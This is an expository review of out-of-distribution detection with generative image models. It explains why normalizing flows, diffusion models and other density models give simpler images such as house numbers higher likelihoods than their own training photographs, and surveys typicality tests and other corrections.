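# Using discriminators and density estimates to detect inputs outside a generative model's training distribution

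## What it means for an image to lie near the training data

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the same source as a machine-learning model's training data. It is needed because a model returns an answer for any input of the right size. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained to separate cats from dogs, which will label an airplane as one or the other. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) describes a more serious case, in which an automated diagnosis system mistakes a disease absent from its training records for a familiar one with high confidence, and the patient gets the wrong treatment.

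Here, a distribution means a source of images together with how often it produces each kind. Images from the source that supplied the training data are in-distribution (ID), and images from any other source are out-of-distribution (OOD). An out-distribution is a particular source of OOD images, such as a collection of house numbers, that researchers use to train or test a detector. The detector computes a score for each image and compares it with a threshold. A false alarm occurs when the detector flags an ID image, and a miss occurs when it fails to flag an OOD image. The score often comes from a density model, which estimates how densely the training distribution covers the region around an image, or from a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish training images from images of some other kind.

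### Where the test is useful

The test is most often used to screen input images before a model acts on them. These images come from real settings, such as a scanner in another hospital or a road in another city. Nobody chose them with the detector in mind, so past error rates are a fair guide to future ones as long as similar images keep arriving.

A developer can also check images that a generative model has produced. *Gaussian Mixture Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Datasets* (2018) describes a quality score that is computed by passing a generated image through a pretrained classifier and finding the training image with the closest activations at one layer. The score falls as the distance between the activations grows. An exact copy of a training image therefore gets the best possible score, even though a good generator must do more than produce images near the data.

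Detection is hardest against an adversary, who alters an image, often imperceptibly, to change a classifier's decision. An adversary who also knows the detector searches for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. Error rates on ordinary photographs are a poor guide to how often that search succeeds.

### Density, support and the data manifold

Density is probability per unit of volume, or per unit of length when the data are single numbers. Suppose a source produces a number between 0 and 0.01 one time in ten and a number between 1 and 10 nine times in ten, evenly within each interval. The density is 0.1/0.01 = 10 on the short interval and 0.9/9 = 0.1 on the long one. So 0.005 has a hundred times the density of 4, even though nine draws in ten land in the long interval. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't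 Know?* that a density value becomes a probability only when summed over a region. The support of this source, the set of values it can produce, consists of the two intervals. The number 0.5 lies outside the support, although it is closer to the dense interval than most draws are.

The idea of rejecting inputs with low density is older than deep learning. *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis*, from 1992, used density estimates to let a classifier reject kinds of fault on which it had no training, and tested this on a NASA diagnosis task. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, identified novel inputs as an important source of error for neural networks in routine use, described a quantitative measure of novelty, and tested it on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee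 Anomaly Detection*, attribute to Bishop a rule that accepts an input *x* when its density *p*(*x*) exceeds a threshold λ, with λ set so that the accepted region holds a chosen share of the distribution, such as 95 per cent.

That share does not determine which region to accept. For a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on 0, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 holds 95 per cent of the probability. So do the region below 1.64 and the whole line with the peak removed, from about −0.063 to 0.063. Bishop's rule picks the shortest region, but length depends on the scale of measurement. If brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a camera stores its square instead, a tenth of the stored values fall below 0.01, where the average density is now 10. The pictures carry the same information as before, but their densities are no longer equal. Le Lan and Dinh base their case against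 density tests on this dependence.

In thousands of dimensions, the region of highest density can contain very little of the probability. A standard normal distribution over 3,072 numbers, the count of pixel values in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, has its highest density at the centre, but nearly every draw lies about √3,072 ≈ 55 units away from it. The inputs whose log-density is close to the distribution's average form its typical set, which contains most of the probability. Researchers work with the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the density that a model assigns to an input. They often report it as bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of pixel values. A lower value means a higher density.

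Natural images take up very little of pixel space. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which someone draws pixel values at random until a person accepts the result as a natural image. In practice, this would never happen. Yet one can always deform a natural image slightly and keep it natural. These two observations motivate the data manifold, a thin, smooth, lower-dimensional region on or near which natural images are supposed to lie. As a toy example, a black picture with one white disc of fixed size has thousands of pixel values, all determined by the disc's two coordinates.

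Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated how many such coordinates real image collections need, using the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 pixel values each, the estimates ranged from 26 to 43, depending on how many neighbours they used. They tested the method on synthetic images whose true number of coordinates they could cap in advance. Even so, they call the manifold hypothesis controversial, and no estimate of this kind can establish that the images lie exactly on a smooth surface.

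If images lie on a lower-dimensional surface in pixel space, their distribution has no ordinary density over that space. A curve drawn on a sheet of paper, for example, has no area, so any finite density over the sheet gives the curve zero probability, even if a source produces only points on the curve and the probability should be one. The density has to be defined and summed along the curve instead. A model that defines its density over the whole sheet can concentrate it more and more tightly around the curve, and the density on the curve then rises without limit.

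### Models that supply the scores

The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) sorts generative models by whether they yield a density. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns an image *x* into a noise vector *z* and back. Its log-likelihood is exact: log *p*(*x*) = log *p*(*z*) + log |det ∂*z*/∂*x*|, where the last term accounts for how much the network stretches or squeezes volume around the image. Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN also give an exact likelihood, by predicting the probability of each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplying these probabilities.

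A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that maps an image to a range of plausible short codes and a decoder that rebuilds the image from a code. Computing an image's exact likelihood would require summing over every possible code, so training instead raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and that bound is then used as the score.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those images from training images. A GAN doesn't provide a density, and Nalisnick and colleagues left GANs out of their experiments because evaluating a GAN's likelihood was an open problem. But training also produces the discriminator, whose ideal output depends only on the density ratio, which is an image's density under the training distribution divided by its density under the generator's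 distribution.

Suppose training images have an average brightness near 0.6 and the generator's images have one near 0.3. A discriminator can separate them by accepting any image brighter than 0.45, but it will then also accept an image of brightness 0.95, which resembles neither group.

A diffusion model learns from training images with varying amounts of added noise. Its central network, the denoiser, estimates the clean image from the noisy one. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly. Like a VAE, it usually gives a bound on the log-likelihood or an approximation of it, not the exact value.

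A model with a good average log-likelihood need not generate good images. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) prove this in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* by mixing a good density model *p* with a useless one *q*, such as white noise, so that 99 samples in 100 come from *q*. The density of the mixture at any image is at least 0.01*p*(*x*), so the log-likelihood drops by at most log 100, or about 4.6 natural-log units. This is a small drop, since different models can differ by thousands of units on a single small photograph.

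### Senses of "near" that disagree

In the simplest sense, two images are near each other when their pixel values differ little. Theis and colleagues cut a window of 28 by 28 pixels from each of 50,000 small photographs, slid the window diagonally one pixel at a time, and found the nearest original to each shifted image. In their examples, a shift of two pixels, which a viewer barely notices, was enough to make an unrelated photograph the nearest neighbour. Conversely, adversarial images stay very close to the originals in pixel distance but change a classifier's output.

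An image belongs to the support of the training distribution if the source could have produced it. A genuine but rare training image therefore belongs to the support, even if it is isolated from the others. For this reason, Li and colleagues separate OOD detection from anomaly detection, since an anomaly may come from a sparse part of the training distribution without any change of source.

People usually care about similarity of content, which can differ in more than one way. Li and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, which changes the appearance but keeps the label (a cartoon cat instead of a photographed one), from semantic shift, which introduces a new class. Whether a detector should flag the cartoon cat depends on what the model behind it can handle. There is also no neutral way to compute similarity of content. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks,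 then showed it dogs. Because nothing in the training had required the network to tell cats from dogs, the internal features of the two overlapped heavily, and a detector based on feature distance did barely better than guessing.

### How researchers test a detector

Most of the published experiments draw on a handful of collections of small images.

| Dataset | Content | Pixel values per image | Intrinsic dimension, as estimated by Pope and colleagues |
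|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 784 | 7–13 |
| FashionMNIST | items of clothing | 784 | no estimate |
| SVHN | house numbers from Google Street View | 3,072 | 9–19 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles in 10 classes | 3,072 | 13–26 |
| CIFAR-100 | objects, animals and scenes in 100 classes | 3,072 | 11–23 |
| CelebA | celebrity faces | 3,072 after shrinking | 9–26 |

The usual test treats one collection as ID and another as OOD. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a flow on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, then scored 10,000 unseen CIFAR-10 images and 26,032 SVHN images. Results are summarized by the AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random ID image above a random OOD image, with ties counting half. If three ID images score 5, 7 and 9 and two OOD images score 4 and 6, the ID image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC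 is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector usually ranks OOD images above ID images. The plain log-likelihood scored 0.105 in this test because the flow usually gave SVHN's house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10's photographs, even though it had trained on CIFAR-10.

The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it does not determine where to put the threshold. Many papers therefore also report the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95 per cent of ID images.

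Results vary greatly with the pair of datasets. CIFAR-10 against SVHN is a standard case of far OOD, where the two datasets have little in common. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is near OOD, where the photographs are similar but the classes differ. The detector in *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) combines a diffusion model's denoising error with the sensitivity of the model's internal features. It averages 0.897 across twelve pairs, but that average hides wide variation. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, it scores 0.986 against SVHN and 0.876 against CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, its score drops to 0.657 against CIFAR-10 and 0.544 against CelebA.

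Scores computed from features can do much better on near pairs. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (2026) applies diffusion models to the output of several image encoders, which are networks that summarise an image as a list of features. With CIFAR-10 as ID, it scores 0.942 against CIFAR-100, where an earlier diffusion-based method scored 0.560. But with CIFAR-100 as ID, it scores 0.806 on the supposedly easy SVHN, behind three older methods. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026), two feature-based scores separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 better as the pretrained encoder gets larger. Part of that gain probably comes from what the encoder learned from other images, so it is weaker evidence of what one can extract from the ID sample alone.

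Careless image preparation can also produce a high score. Bomatter and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of CIFAR-10 with CelebA in which the AUROC was 0.999 when the experimenters enlarged the lower-resolution images and 0.502 when they shrank the higher-resolution ones. The detector had been picking up the blur that enlarging introduced.

### Three strengths of claim

An AUROC measures how well one detector separates one pair of datasets. It does not establish how well that detector would perform on a third dataset, however plausible the extrapolation seems.

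Under stated assumptions, a detector's average false-alarm rate can be guaranteed. Suppose an operator scores 999 held-out ID images and flags a new image only if its score ranks among the 50 most suspicious of the 1,000. If the new image comes from the same source, every rank is equally likely, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent, however good or bad the model that produced the scores. Bomatter and colleagues prove that their own detector controls the false-alarm rate, and they note that a poorer model should lead to more misses without affecting that rate. The guarantee does not limit misses. Even when the overall rate holds, false alarms may fall mostly on one kind of ID image, such as night scenes.

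A certificate is a proved statement about every input in a stated set. For example, it might establish that changing each pixel value of a particular image by up to 1/255 cannot move the detector's score across the threshold. This kind of claim is needed against adversaries because they look for the worst image in the set, and an average does not constrain the worst case. A certificate requires an exact description of the set. Pixel distance makes a set easy to describe, but nobody has an exact description of all the images whose content is unlike CIFAR-10.

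## Why density models give strange images high scores

A density model can give images from another source higher scores than images from its own training distribution. Researchers have studied this failure most closely in normalizing flows. Flows compute log-likelihoods exactly, so a loose bound or a poor approximation cannot explain the failure in these models.

### From an image to its log-likelihood

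A flow's log-likelihood for an image *x* is the sum of two terms, log *p*(*z*) and log |det ∂*z*/∂*x*|. The first is the log-density of the noise vector *z* under a fixed, simple distribution, usually a standard normal for each entry. For a standard normal and *D* pixel values, this term equals −½‖*z*‖² − (*D*/2) log 2π, where ‖*z*‖ is the distance of *z* from the origin, so it falls as *z* moves away from the origin.

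The second term accounts for stretching. Suppose the flow stretches the space around an image tenfold in one direction. A short interval around the image then maps to an interval ten times as long in noise space, which holds about ten times the probability. The density at the image is therefore ten times *p*(*z*), which adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the log-density. Training thus rewards a flow for stretching space around the training images, as long as their noise vectors stay close to the origin.

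RealNVP and Glow, two widely used flows, chain together coupling layers. A coupling layer keeps some of the pixel values unchanged and feeds them to a neural network, which computes a shift *t* and a log-scale *s* for each of the other values. The layer then replaces each of those other values *x* with (*x* + *t*) × exp(*s*). Later layers swap the roles, so every value eventually changes. Each layer adds the sum of its *s* values to the second term of the log-likelihood.

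Suppose a layer takes two neighbouring pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. It copies the first and predicts that the second will match it, by setting *t* to minus the first pixel's brightness and *s* to log 10. If the two values are 0.50 and 0.52, the second becomes 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. The stretching adds 2.3 to the log-likelihood, and the distance from the origin subtracts only ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. If the values are 0.50 and 0.90, the second becomes 4, so the stretching still adds 2.3 but the distance subtracts 8. The layer therefore scores smooth pairs higher than sharp edges, whatever the picture shows.

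Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers add a random fraction to each one before training, because a flow could otherwise assign unlimited density to the whole numbers. With this convention, a model that spread its density evenly over the range would score 8 bits per dimension.

### House numbers ahead of photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow flow on FashionMNIST and another on CIFAR-10. They then used each model to score images from its training dataset, images of the same size from a visually simpler dataset, and two kinds of artificial image. The table gives the average bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher density.

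| Images scored | Flow trained on FashionMNIST | Flow trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2.902 | 3.386 |
| Unseen images from the same collection | 2.958 | 3.464 |
| Simpler collection (MNIST; SVHN) | 1.833 | 2.389 |
| A single flat colour (black; mid-grey) | 0.339 | 0.589 |
| Random pixel values | 8.686 | 15.773 |

The flow trained on CIFAR-10 gives SVHN's house numbers a higher density than unseen CIFAR-10 photographs, by 1.075 bits per dimension. Over 3,072 pixel values, the gap is about 3,300 bits, which means the density is typically higher by a factor of more than 10⁹⁹⁰. A blank grey square gets an even higher density. The flow gives random pixels a far lower density, so the density carries some information about what images look like in general.

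Histograms of the log-likelihoods showed the whole SVHN collection shifted towards higher values, so its higher average was not caused by a few extreme images. A flow trained on CelebA also gave SVHN higher likelihoods. A flow trained on ImageNet gave SVHN much higher likelihoods than ImageNet, and gave CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 modestly higher ones. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with RealNVP, and with a PixelCNN and a VAE on both pairs in the table. SVHN had higher likelihoods throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows made almost no difference.

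The failure occurs in only one direction. A flow trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 a lower density than SVHN, and a flow trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST a lower density than MNIST. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) measured the asymmetry in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. Their Glow flow had an AUROC of 0.055 when trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN. When they swapped the datasets, the AUROC was 0.991, so testing only that arrangement would have made density seem an almost perfect detector.

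To find the source of the problem, Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the two terms of the log-likelihood separately. The noise vectors of SVHN images had slightly lower densities than those of CIFAR-10 images, but the stretching term was much higher for SVHN, so the ordinary flow gave SVHN the higher total. The researchers therefore trained a constant-volume version of Glow, whose coupling layers shift pixel values without scaling them, so the stretching term is identical for every image. This model still gave SVHN images higher scores than CIFAR-10 images, so removing the influence of stretching doesn't fix the problem.

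### Variance and curvature

Nalisnick and colleagues then asked when any collection of images would outscore the training data. They approximated the log-density around a central image by a quadratic function, and assumed that both collections have this central image as their average. The OOD collection's average log-likelihood minus the ID collection's is then roughly

½ Tr[*H*(Σ_OOD − Σ_ID)].

Here *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density at the centre, which measures how sharply it curves, and each Σ is a collection's covariance matrix, which measures how widely its pixel values vary. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Around a peak, the log-density curves downwards and *H* is negative, so the collection that varies less has the higher average log-density. For example, if the model is a one-dimensional standard normal distribution, the log-density of its own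 draws averages ½ below the peak, while draws with the same mean and half the standard deviation average only ⅛ below it.

For the constant-volume flow, the expression simplifies to (1/2σ²)(12.3α₁² + 6.5α₂² + 14.5α₃²). The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variances exceed SVHN's in each colour channel, summed over all positions. "Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" describes this relationship by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The α values depend on the flow's weights, and σ² is the variance of the noise distribution. Because the α values are squared, the result can't be negative for any weights the flow learns.

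The argument also implies that moving every pixel value closer to mid-grey should raise the density, because it reduces a collection's variance. Nalisnick and colleagues found that it did for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The ImageNet results fit too, since ImageNet has the highest variance of the collections they compared and the lowest likelihood under its own flow.

The weak point of the derivation is its quadratic approximation. A quadratic log-density is a single Gaussian, and the derivation also effectively treats the flow as a linear map by ignoring how each layer's shifts depend on the rest of the image. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) object in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* that real datasets form clusters. FashionMNIST, for example, contains trousers and sneakers, and a low-variance dataset with the same average image can resemble neither.

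Kamoi and Kobayashi propose another cause, which is that a flow can stretch and bend a connected noise distribution to fit the data but cannot split it, so some density remains in the gaps between clusters. They trained a small flow on two separate clusters of points in the plane and tested it on points between them. The average log-likelihood was −4.87 for the points in the gap, only slightly below the −3.25 for the training distribution. When they replaced the noise distribution with a mixture of two Gaussians, one per cluster, the average for the gap points fell to −40.11.

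The change also helped with images. For a Glow flow trained on trousers and sneakers, using two Gaussians raised the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits from 1,372 to 2,680. But the digits still scored too well when Kamoi and Kobayashi trained a flow with ordinary noise on trousers alone or sneakers alone, so gaps between clusters can explain only part of the effect. The remedy also requires assigning each training image to a cluster in advance, and Kamoi and Kobayashi used small subsets of the data because the full collections would have required many clusters.

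### Divergence and entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from an identity that needs no approximation. If images come from a distribution *Q* and a model has density *p*, then

average log *p*(*x*) = −KL(*Q*‖*p*) − H(*Q*).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*Q*‖*p*), is the average of log *q*(*x*) − log *p*(*x*) over images from *Q*, where *q* is the density of *Q*. It is zero when the model matches *Q* and positive otherwise. The entropy H(*Q*) is the average of −log *q*(*x*), and it grows as *Q* spreads over more possible images. A detector should respond to the divergence, but the average log-likelihood also includes the entropy, which depends on the incoming images and not on the model.

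Even a perfect model can score OOD images higher on average than training images. Suppose the training source produces the same blank picture half the time and otherwise picks one of 1,024 textured pictures at random. A perfect model gives the blank picture a probability of 1/2, or a log-probability of −1 bit, and each textured picture 1/2,048, or −11 bits. Pictures from this source average −6 bits, while pictures from a different source that produces only the blank picture average −1 bit. The blank-only source has a divergence of 1 bit from the model and an entropy of 0, whereas the training source has a divergence of 0 and an entropy of 6 bits.

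This explains the direction of the failure, assuming that CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST have higher entropy than SVHN and MNIST. It also fits the high scores of flat grey squares, since a source of such images has almost no entropy. A higher average score does not guarantee that most OOD images outscore most ID images, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add a bound. If the average OOD score exceeds the average ID score by μ, and the difference between the scores of a random OOD image and a random ID image has standard deviation σ, then the OOD image scores higher with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². When σ is a quarter of μ, this probability is at least about 94 per cent, so the AUROC is at most about 0.06.

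They did not measure the two terms separately, because estimating entropy in thousands of dimensions is hard. The figures from Nalisnick and colleagues allow a partial check. A flow trained on SVHN scored 2.057 bits per dimension on unseen SVHN images, or about 6,320 bits per image. Since a divergence can't be negative, the entropy of SVHN is at most 6,320 bits. The CIFAR-10 flow averaged about 7,340 bits per image on the same images, so the divergence between SVHN and the CIFAR-10 flow is at least 1,020 bits. This divergence raises the bit count for house numbers, but by too little to offset the difference in entropy, which is thousands of bits in the opposite direction.

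Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem discuss an objection to their own account. The blank picture in the example above is in the support of the training source, but house numbers presumably lie outside the support of CIFAR-10, so a perfect model would give them zero density. The divergence would then be infinite and their average log-likelihood would be minus infinity, however low their entropy. Trained models give them finite log-likelihoods, so the models must be placing density where the training distribution has none. Entropy explains why simple images score high when density is misplaced this way, but something else must cause the models to misplace it.

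### Pixels predicted from their neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for that cause inside the coupling layers. As in the two-pixel example, a layer gets a high score by predicting the values it changes from the values it copies. In a standard RealNVP, many layers split the image in a checkerboard pattern, so every pixel to be predicted has known pixels on all sides. Copying the neighbours' brightness works well on nearly any image with smooth areas. A flow trained only on FashionMNIST predicted the missing pixels of MNIST digits about as accurately as those of clothing. Its scales were largest in flat backgrounds and large patches of one colour, which are common in SVHN and MNIST.

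Kirichenko and colleagues found similar evidence in the noise vectors. When they arranged a vector's entries back into the shape of the image, the outlines of the original digit were still visible. If the flow had encoded which object the picture showed, the entries would not line up with the picture's edges.

Hiding a pixel's neighbours did not stop the flow from predicting unfamiliar images accurately. In one experiment, a flow trained on clothing had layers that predicted the bottom half of the image from the top half, then the top from the bottom, and so on. The first layer predicted badly, as expected, but the second and third predicted almost perfectly, even on digits. A network trained on clothing could not work out the top of a digit from its bottom half alone. The first layer had encoded a copy of the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it.

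Blocking these shortcuts improved detection, which is stronger evidence for the explanation than the visualisations alone. Kirichenko and colleagues forced the network inside each coupling layer to pass its information through a bottleneck of 100, 50 or 10 numbers. As the bottleneck shrank, a model trained on FashionMNIST gave MNIST digits lower density while the density of FashionMNIST images stayed the same, so the training images correctly ranked higher. In a model trained on CelebA, the same change narrowed the gap, but SVHN images still had slightly higher density than CelebA images.

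Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the density of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, and it separated the two completely. According to the variance argument, no choice of weights could give SVHN a lower density than CIFAR-10, but that conclusion holds for an approximation of constant-volume flows and not for all flows. The separation did not carry over to other collections, however. A flow trained to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA still gave SVHN about the same density as CIFAR-10.

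Ordinary training does not push a flow towards such a solution, and Kirichenko and colleagues prove a simple result that shows why it need not. Given any density with an upper limit, one can draw a ball around each training image, small enough that the balls together hold at most half of the probability. One can then keep the density inside the balls as it is and move the rest of the probability into tiny regions around any chosen OOD images. The smaller these regions are, the higher the density there. The new model gives every training image the same density as before, so its training loss is also the same. The construction is artificial, because unseen images from the training distribution would get zero density, which a held-out set would reveal. Still, it shows that where a flow puts its remaining density depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

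High dimension alone does not explain the failure either. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on 1,792 features from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, instead of on the 3,072 pixel values. With SVHN as OOD, the AUROC rose from 0.063 to 0.9999 when CelebA was ID, and from 0.060 to 0.733 when CIFAR-10 was ID. As with other pretrained encoders, part of that gain probably comes from EfficientNet's training on photographs outside the ID sample.

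The local prediction and entropy explanations complement each other. The entropy identity holds for any model with a density, but it does not determine how large the divergence will be. The study of coupling layers gives a reason to expect a small divergence, because most of what a flow learns from CIFAR-10, such as the tendency of neighbouring pixels to match, is equally true of images of house numbers. The variance argument predicts the right direction in several cases, but it has the least support as an explanation of how real flows behave.

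### The same ranking in newer models

The problem also occurs in models without coupling layers, which only certain flows use. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several kinds of model and compared the rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. A diffusion model's ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with that of PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, and 0.75 with that of iGPT, which predicts pixels with the kind of network used for text. All of them ranked smooth images with plain backgrounds highest and busy, textured ones lowest. The PixelCNN++ ranking also had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking by how small each image becomes under JPEG compression.

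In their most surprising experiment, Lu and colleagues trained iGPT and Glow on a single complex image, the one with the lowest density in the CIFAR-10 training set. Both models still gave simpler test images higher densities. Their rankings had a correlation with those from full training of at least 0.94 for iGPT and 0.84 for Glow. It is hard to attribute this preference to simple images in the training data, since there were none. Lu and colleagues offer no definitive explanation for it. The one exception they report is DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, whose ranking was almost unrelated to those of the diffusion model, PixelCNN++ and iGPT. They suspect that CIFAR-10's low resolution is the cause. The score they computed for DINOv2 is also not a true density, since it need not sum to one.

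*Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) also confirms the bias towards simple images in rectified flows, a newer relative of diffusion models, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) still treats it as an open problem for flows. The bias also appears within a single dataset. In *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026), a model trained on small ImageNet photographs gives its highest densities to single objects on plain backgrounds and its lowest to dense textures. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) describes a similar result by Guth and colleagues, who found that the log-likelihoods of ImageNet photographs vary widely. A detector that rejects low densities would therefore first reject the most detailed photographs in its own training distribution.

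Li and colleagues tested a diffusion transformer, a modern image generator, trained on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. They scored images by the diffusion loss, which approximates a bound on the log-likelihood. The score detected images from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, reasonably well, but it failed badly on a collection of textures. When they added noise to the texture images, the model often restored them accurately, although it had never trained on them. A good denoiser apparently learns to clean up many kinds of patterns, including some absent from its training set.

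### The images with the highest density

All these comparisons use existing image collections. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) instead searches directly for the images to which a diffusion model gives the highest density. An ordinary diffusion sampler removes noise in small steps and adds a little randomness at each one. The paper's sampler does the same until it reaches a chosen noise level, then stops adding randomness and follows a deterministic path to a finished image.

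They derived this procedure from an exact equation for the densest image that a given noisy image could turn into. Solving that equation would take far too much computation, since it involves inverting a matrix of second derivatives and computing third derivatives. The simplified version finds the true peak only when the data follow a Gaussian distribution, so it is not guaranteed to find the maximum for real images. It still found much higher densities than ordinary sampling. On CIFAR-10, they compared its results with 512 ordinary completions of the same noisy image at several noise levels, and none had a higher density.

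When the switch was at a high noise level, the images it found were nearly blank. At moderate levels they looked like cartoons, with flat areas of colour, and at low levels they were blurry. This happened with models trained on faces, churches and ImageNet, even though the training sets contained no cartoons. Ordinary sampling almost never returns such images because, despite their high density, they occupy too little volume to have much total probability. The same is true of the region around the centre of the 3,072-dimensional normal distribution.

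Karczewski and colleagues also took 192 test photographs of faces and blurred them by increasing amounts. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across all versions, the log-likelihood had a correlation of −0.97 with the size of the image as a compressed PNG file. That figure probably overstates the relationship among sharp photographs, since the heavily blurred copies widen the range of both quantities. But the blurring result doesn't depend on the correlation. Someone who tries to make a generated image more faithful to the training data by raising its likelihood may end up with a smoother picture that resembles the data less.

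### Density and the probability of another source

Suppose that a model's density were exactly right. Li and colleagues argue that it would still answer a different question from the one a detector has to settle. The detector should estimate how probable it is that *x* came from another source, and by Bayes' rule the odds are

*P*(OOD | *x*) / *P*(ID | *x*) = [*p*(*x* | OOD) / *p*(*x* | ID)] × [*P*(OOD) / *P*(ID)].

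A density model estimates only *p*(*x* | ID), the denominator of the first fraction. The last fraction, the relative frequency of the two sources, is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect the ranking. But the numerator, *p*(*x* | OOD), varies between images, so leaving it out can change the ranking. Suppose the ID density is 100 at one image and 1 at another, while the OOD density is 1,000 at the first and 0.001 at the second. If both sources are equally common, the odds are ten to one that the first image is OOD and a thousand to one that the second is ID. Yet a threshold on the ID density would reject the second image before the first.

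Li and colleagues illustrate the conflict with an example in which each input is a single number. The ID source is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD source is the same distribution shifted to a mean of 2. The model is also a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, but its mean μ is adjustable. With μ set to 0, the model matches the ID source exactly, and the AUROC is 0.855. Some errors come from ID draws such as −2, which the model scores as suspicious even though the OOD source almost never produces them. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the model describes the data less and less well, but its score ends up ranking larger numbers as more suspicious than smaller ones. This is the best possible ranking for this pair of sources, and it raises the AUROC to 0.921.

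The improvement depends on knowing where the OOD source lies. If its mean were −2 instead of 2, the same distorted model would have an AUROC of 0.079, while the accurate model would still have 0.855. The example shows that a model can fit the ID data better but rank a particular OOD source less accurately, or the reverse.

The conflict also appears with real data. Li and colleagues modeled the features of an ImageNet classifier as a mixture of Gaussians, one for each class. As they gradually changed the Gaussians from the shape of the training features to a sphere, the fit to the ID data steadily worsened, while detection of ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from other classes, steadily improved. They also trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on CelebA and tested how well they detected CIFAR-10 images. The flows with the poorest fit detected them badly, but beyond a certain point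 the AUROC fell as the likelihood of CelebA images continued to improve.

One reason is that a density model has to describe everything about its training data, including details that a detector should ignore. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, and breeds within each species are too, each cat breed is 100 times as frequent as each dog breed. A model that learned these frequencies correctly would rate every dog as 100 times more suspicious than every cat, which doesn't help to detect an airplane. A model of species alone would rate dogs and cats equally, but someone would have to choose those categories beforehand, based on what the detector should flag.

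## Corrections to the density score

A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs, but no one has seen it generate a house number. The trained model must therefore contain some information that the plain log-likelihood does not capture. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several ways to extract it, most of which change only the score computed from the trained model.

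### Testing for typicality

One approach rejects inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. The standard normal distribution over 3,072 numbers shows why this might help. At distance *r* from the centre, its log-density is −*r*²/2 plus a constant. The squared distance of a random draw is a sum of 3,072 squared entries that average 1 each, so it averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. Nearly every draw therefore lies between 53 and 58 units from the centre, with an average of about √3,072 ≈ 55.4. At that distance, the log-density is 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats (natural-log units) lower than at the centre. Almost no draws land near the centre, despite its higher density, because the region has so little volume. The volume of a thin shell grows as *r*³⁰⁷¹, which outweighs the fall in density until *r* reaches about 55.4.

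A density threshold would accept the centre before any of these draws. A typicality test instead measures how far an input's log-density is from the average. The log-density of a random draw has a standard deviation of about 39 nats, so the centre is 39 standard deviations above the average and the test flags it.

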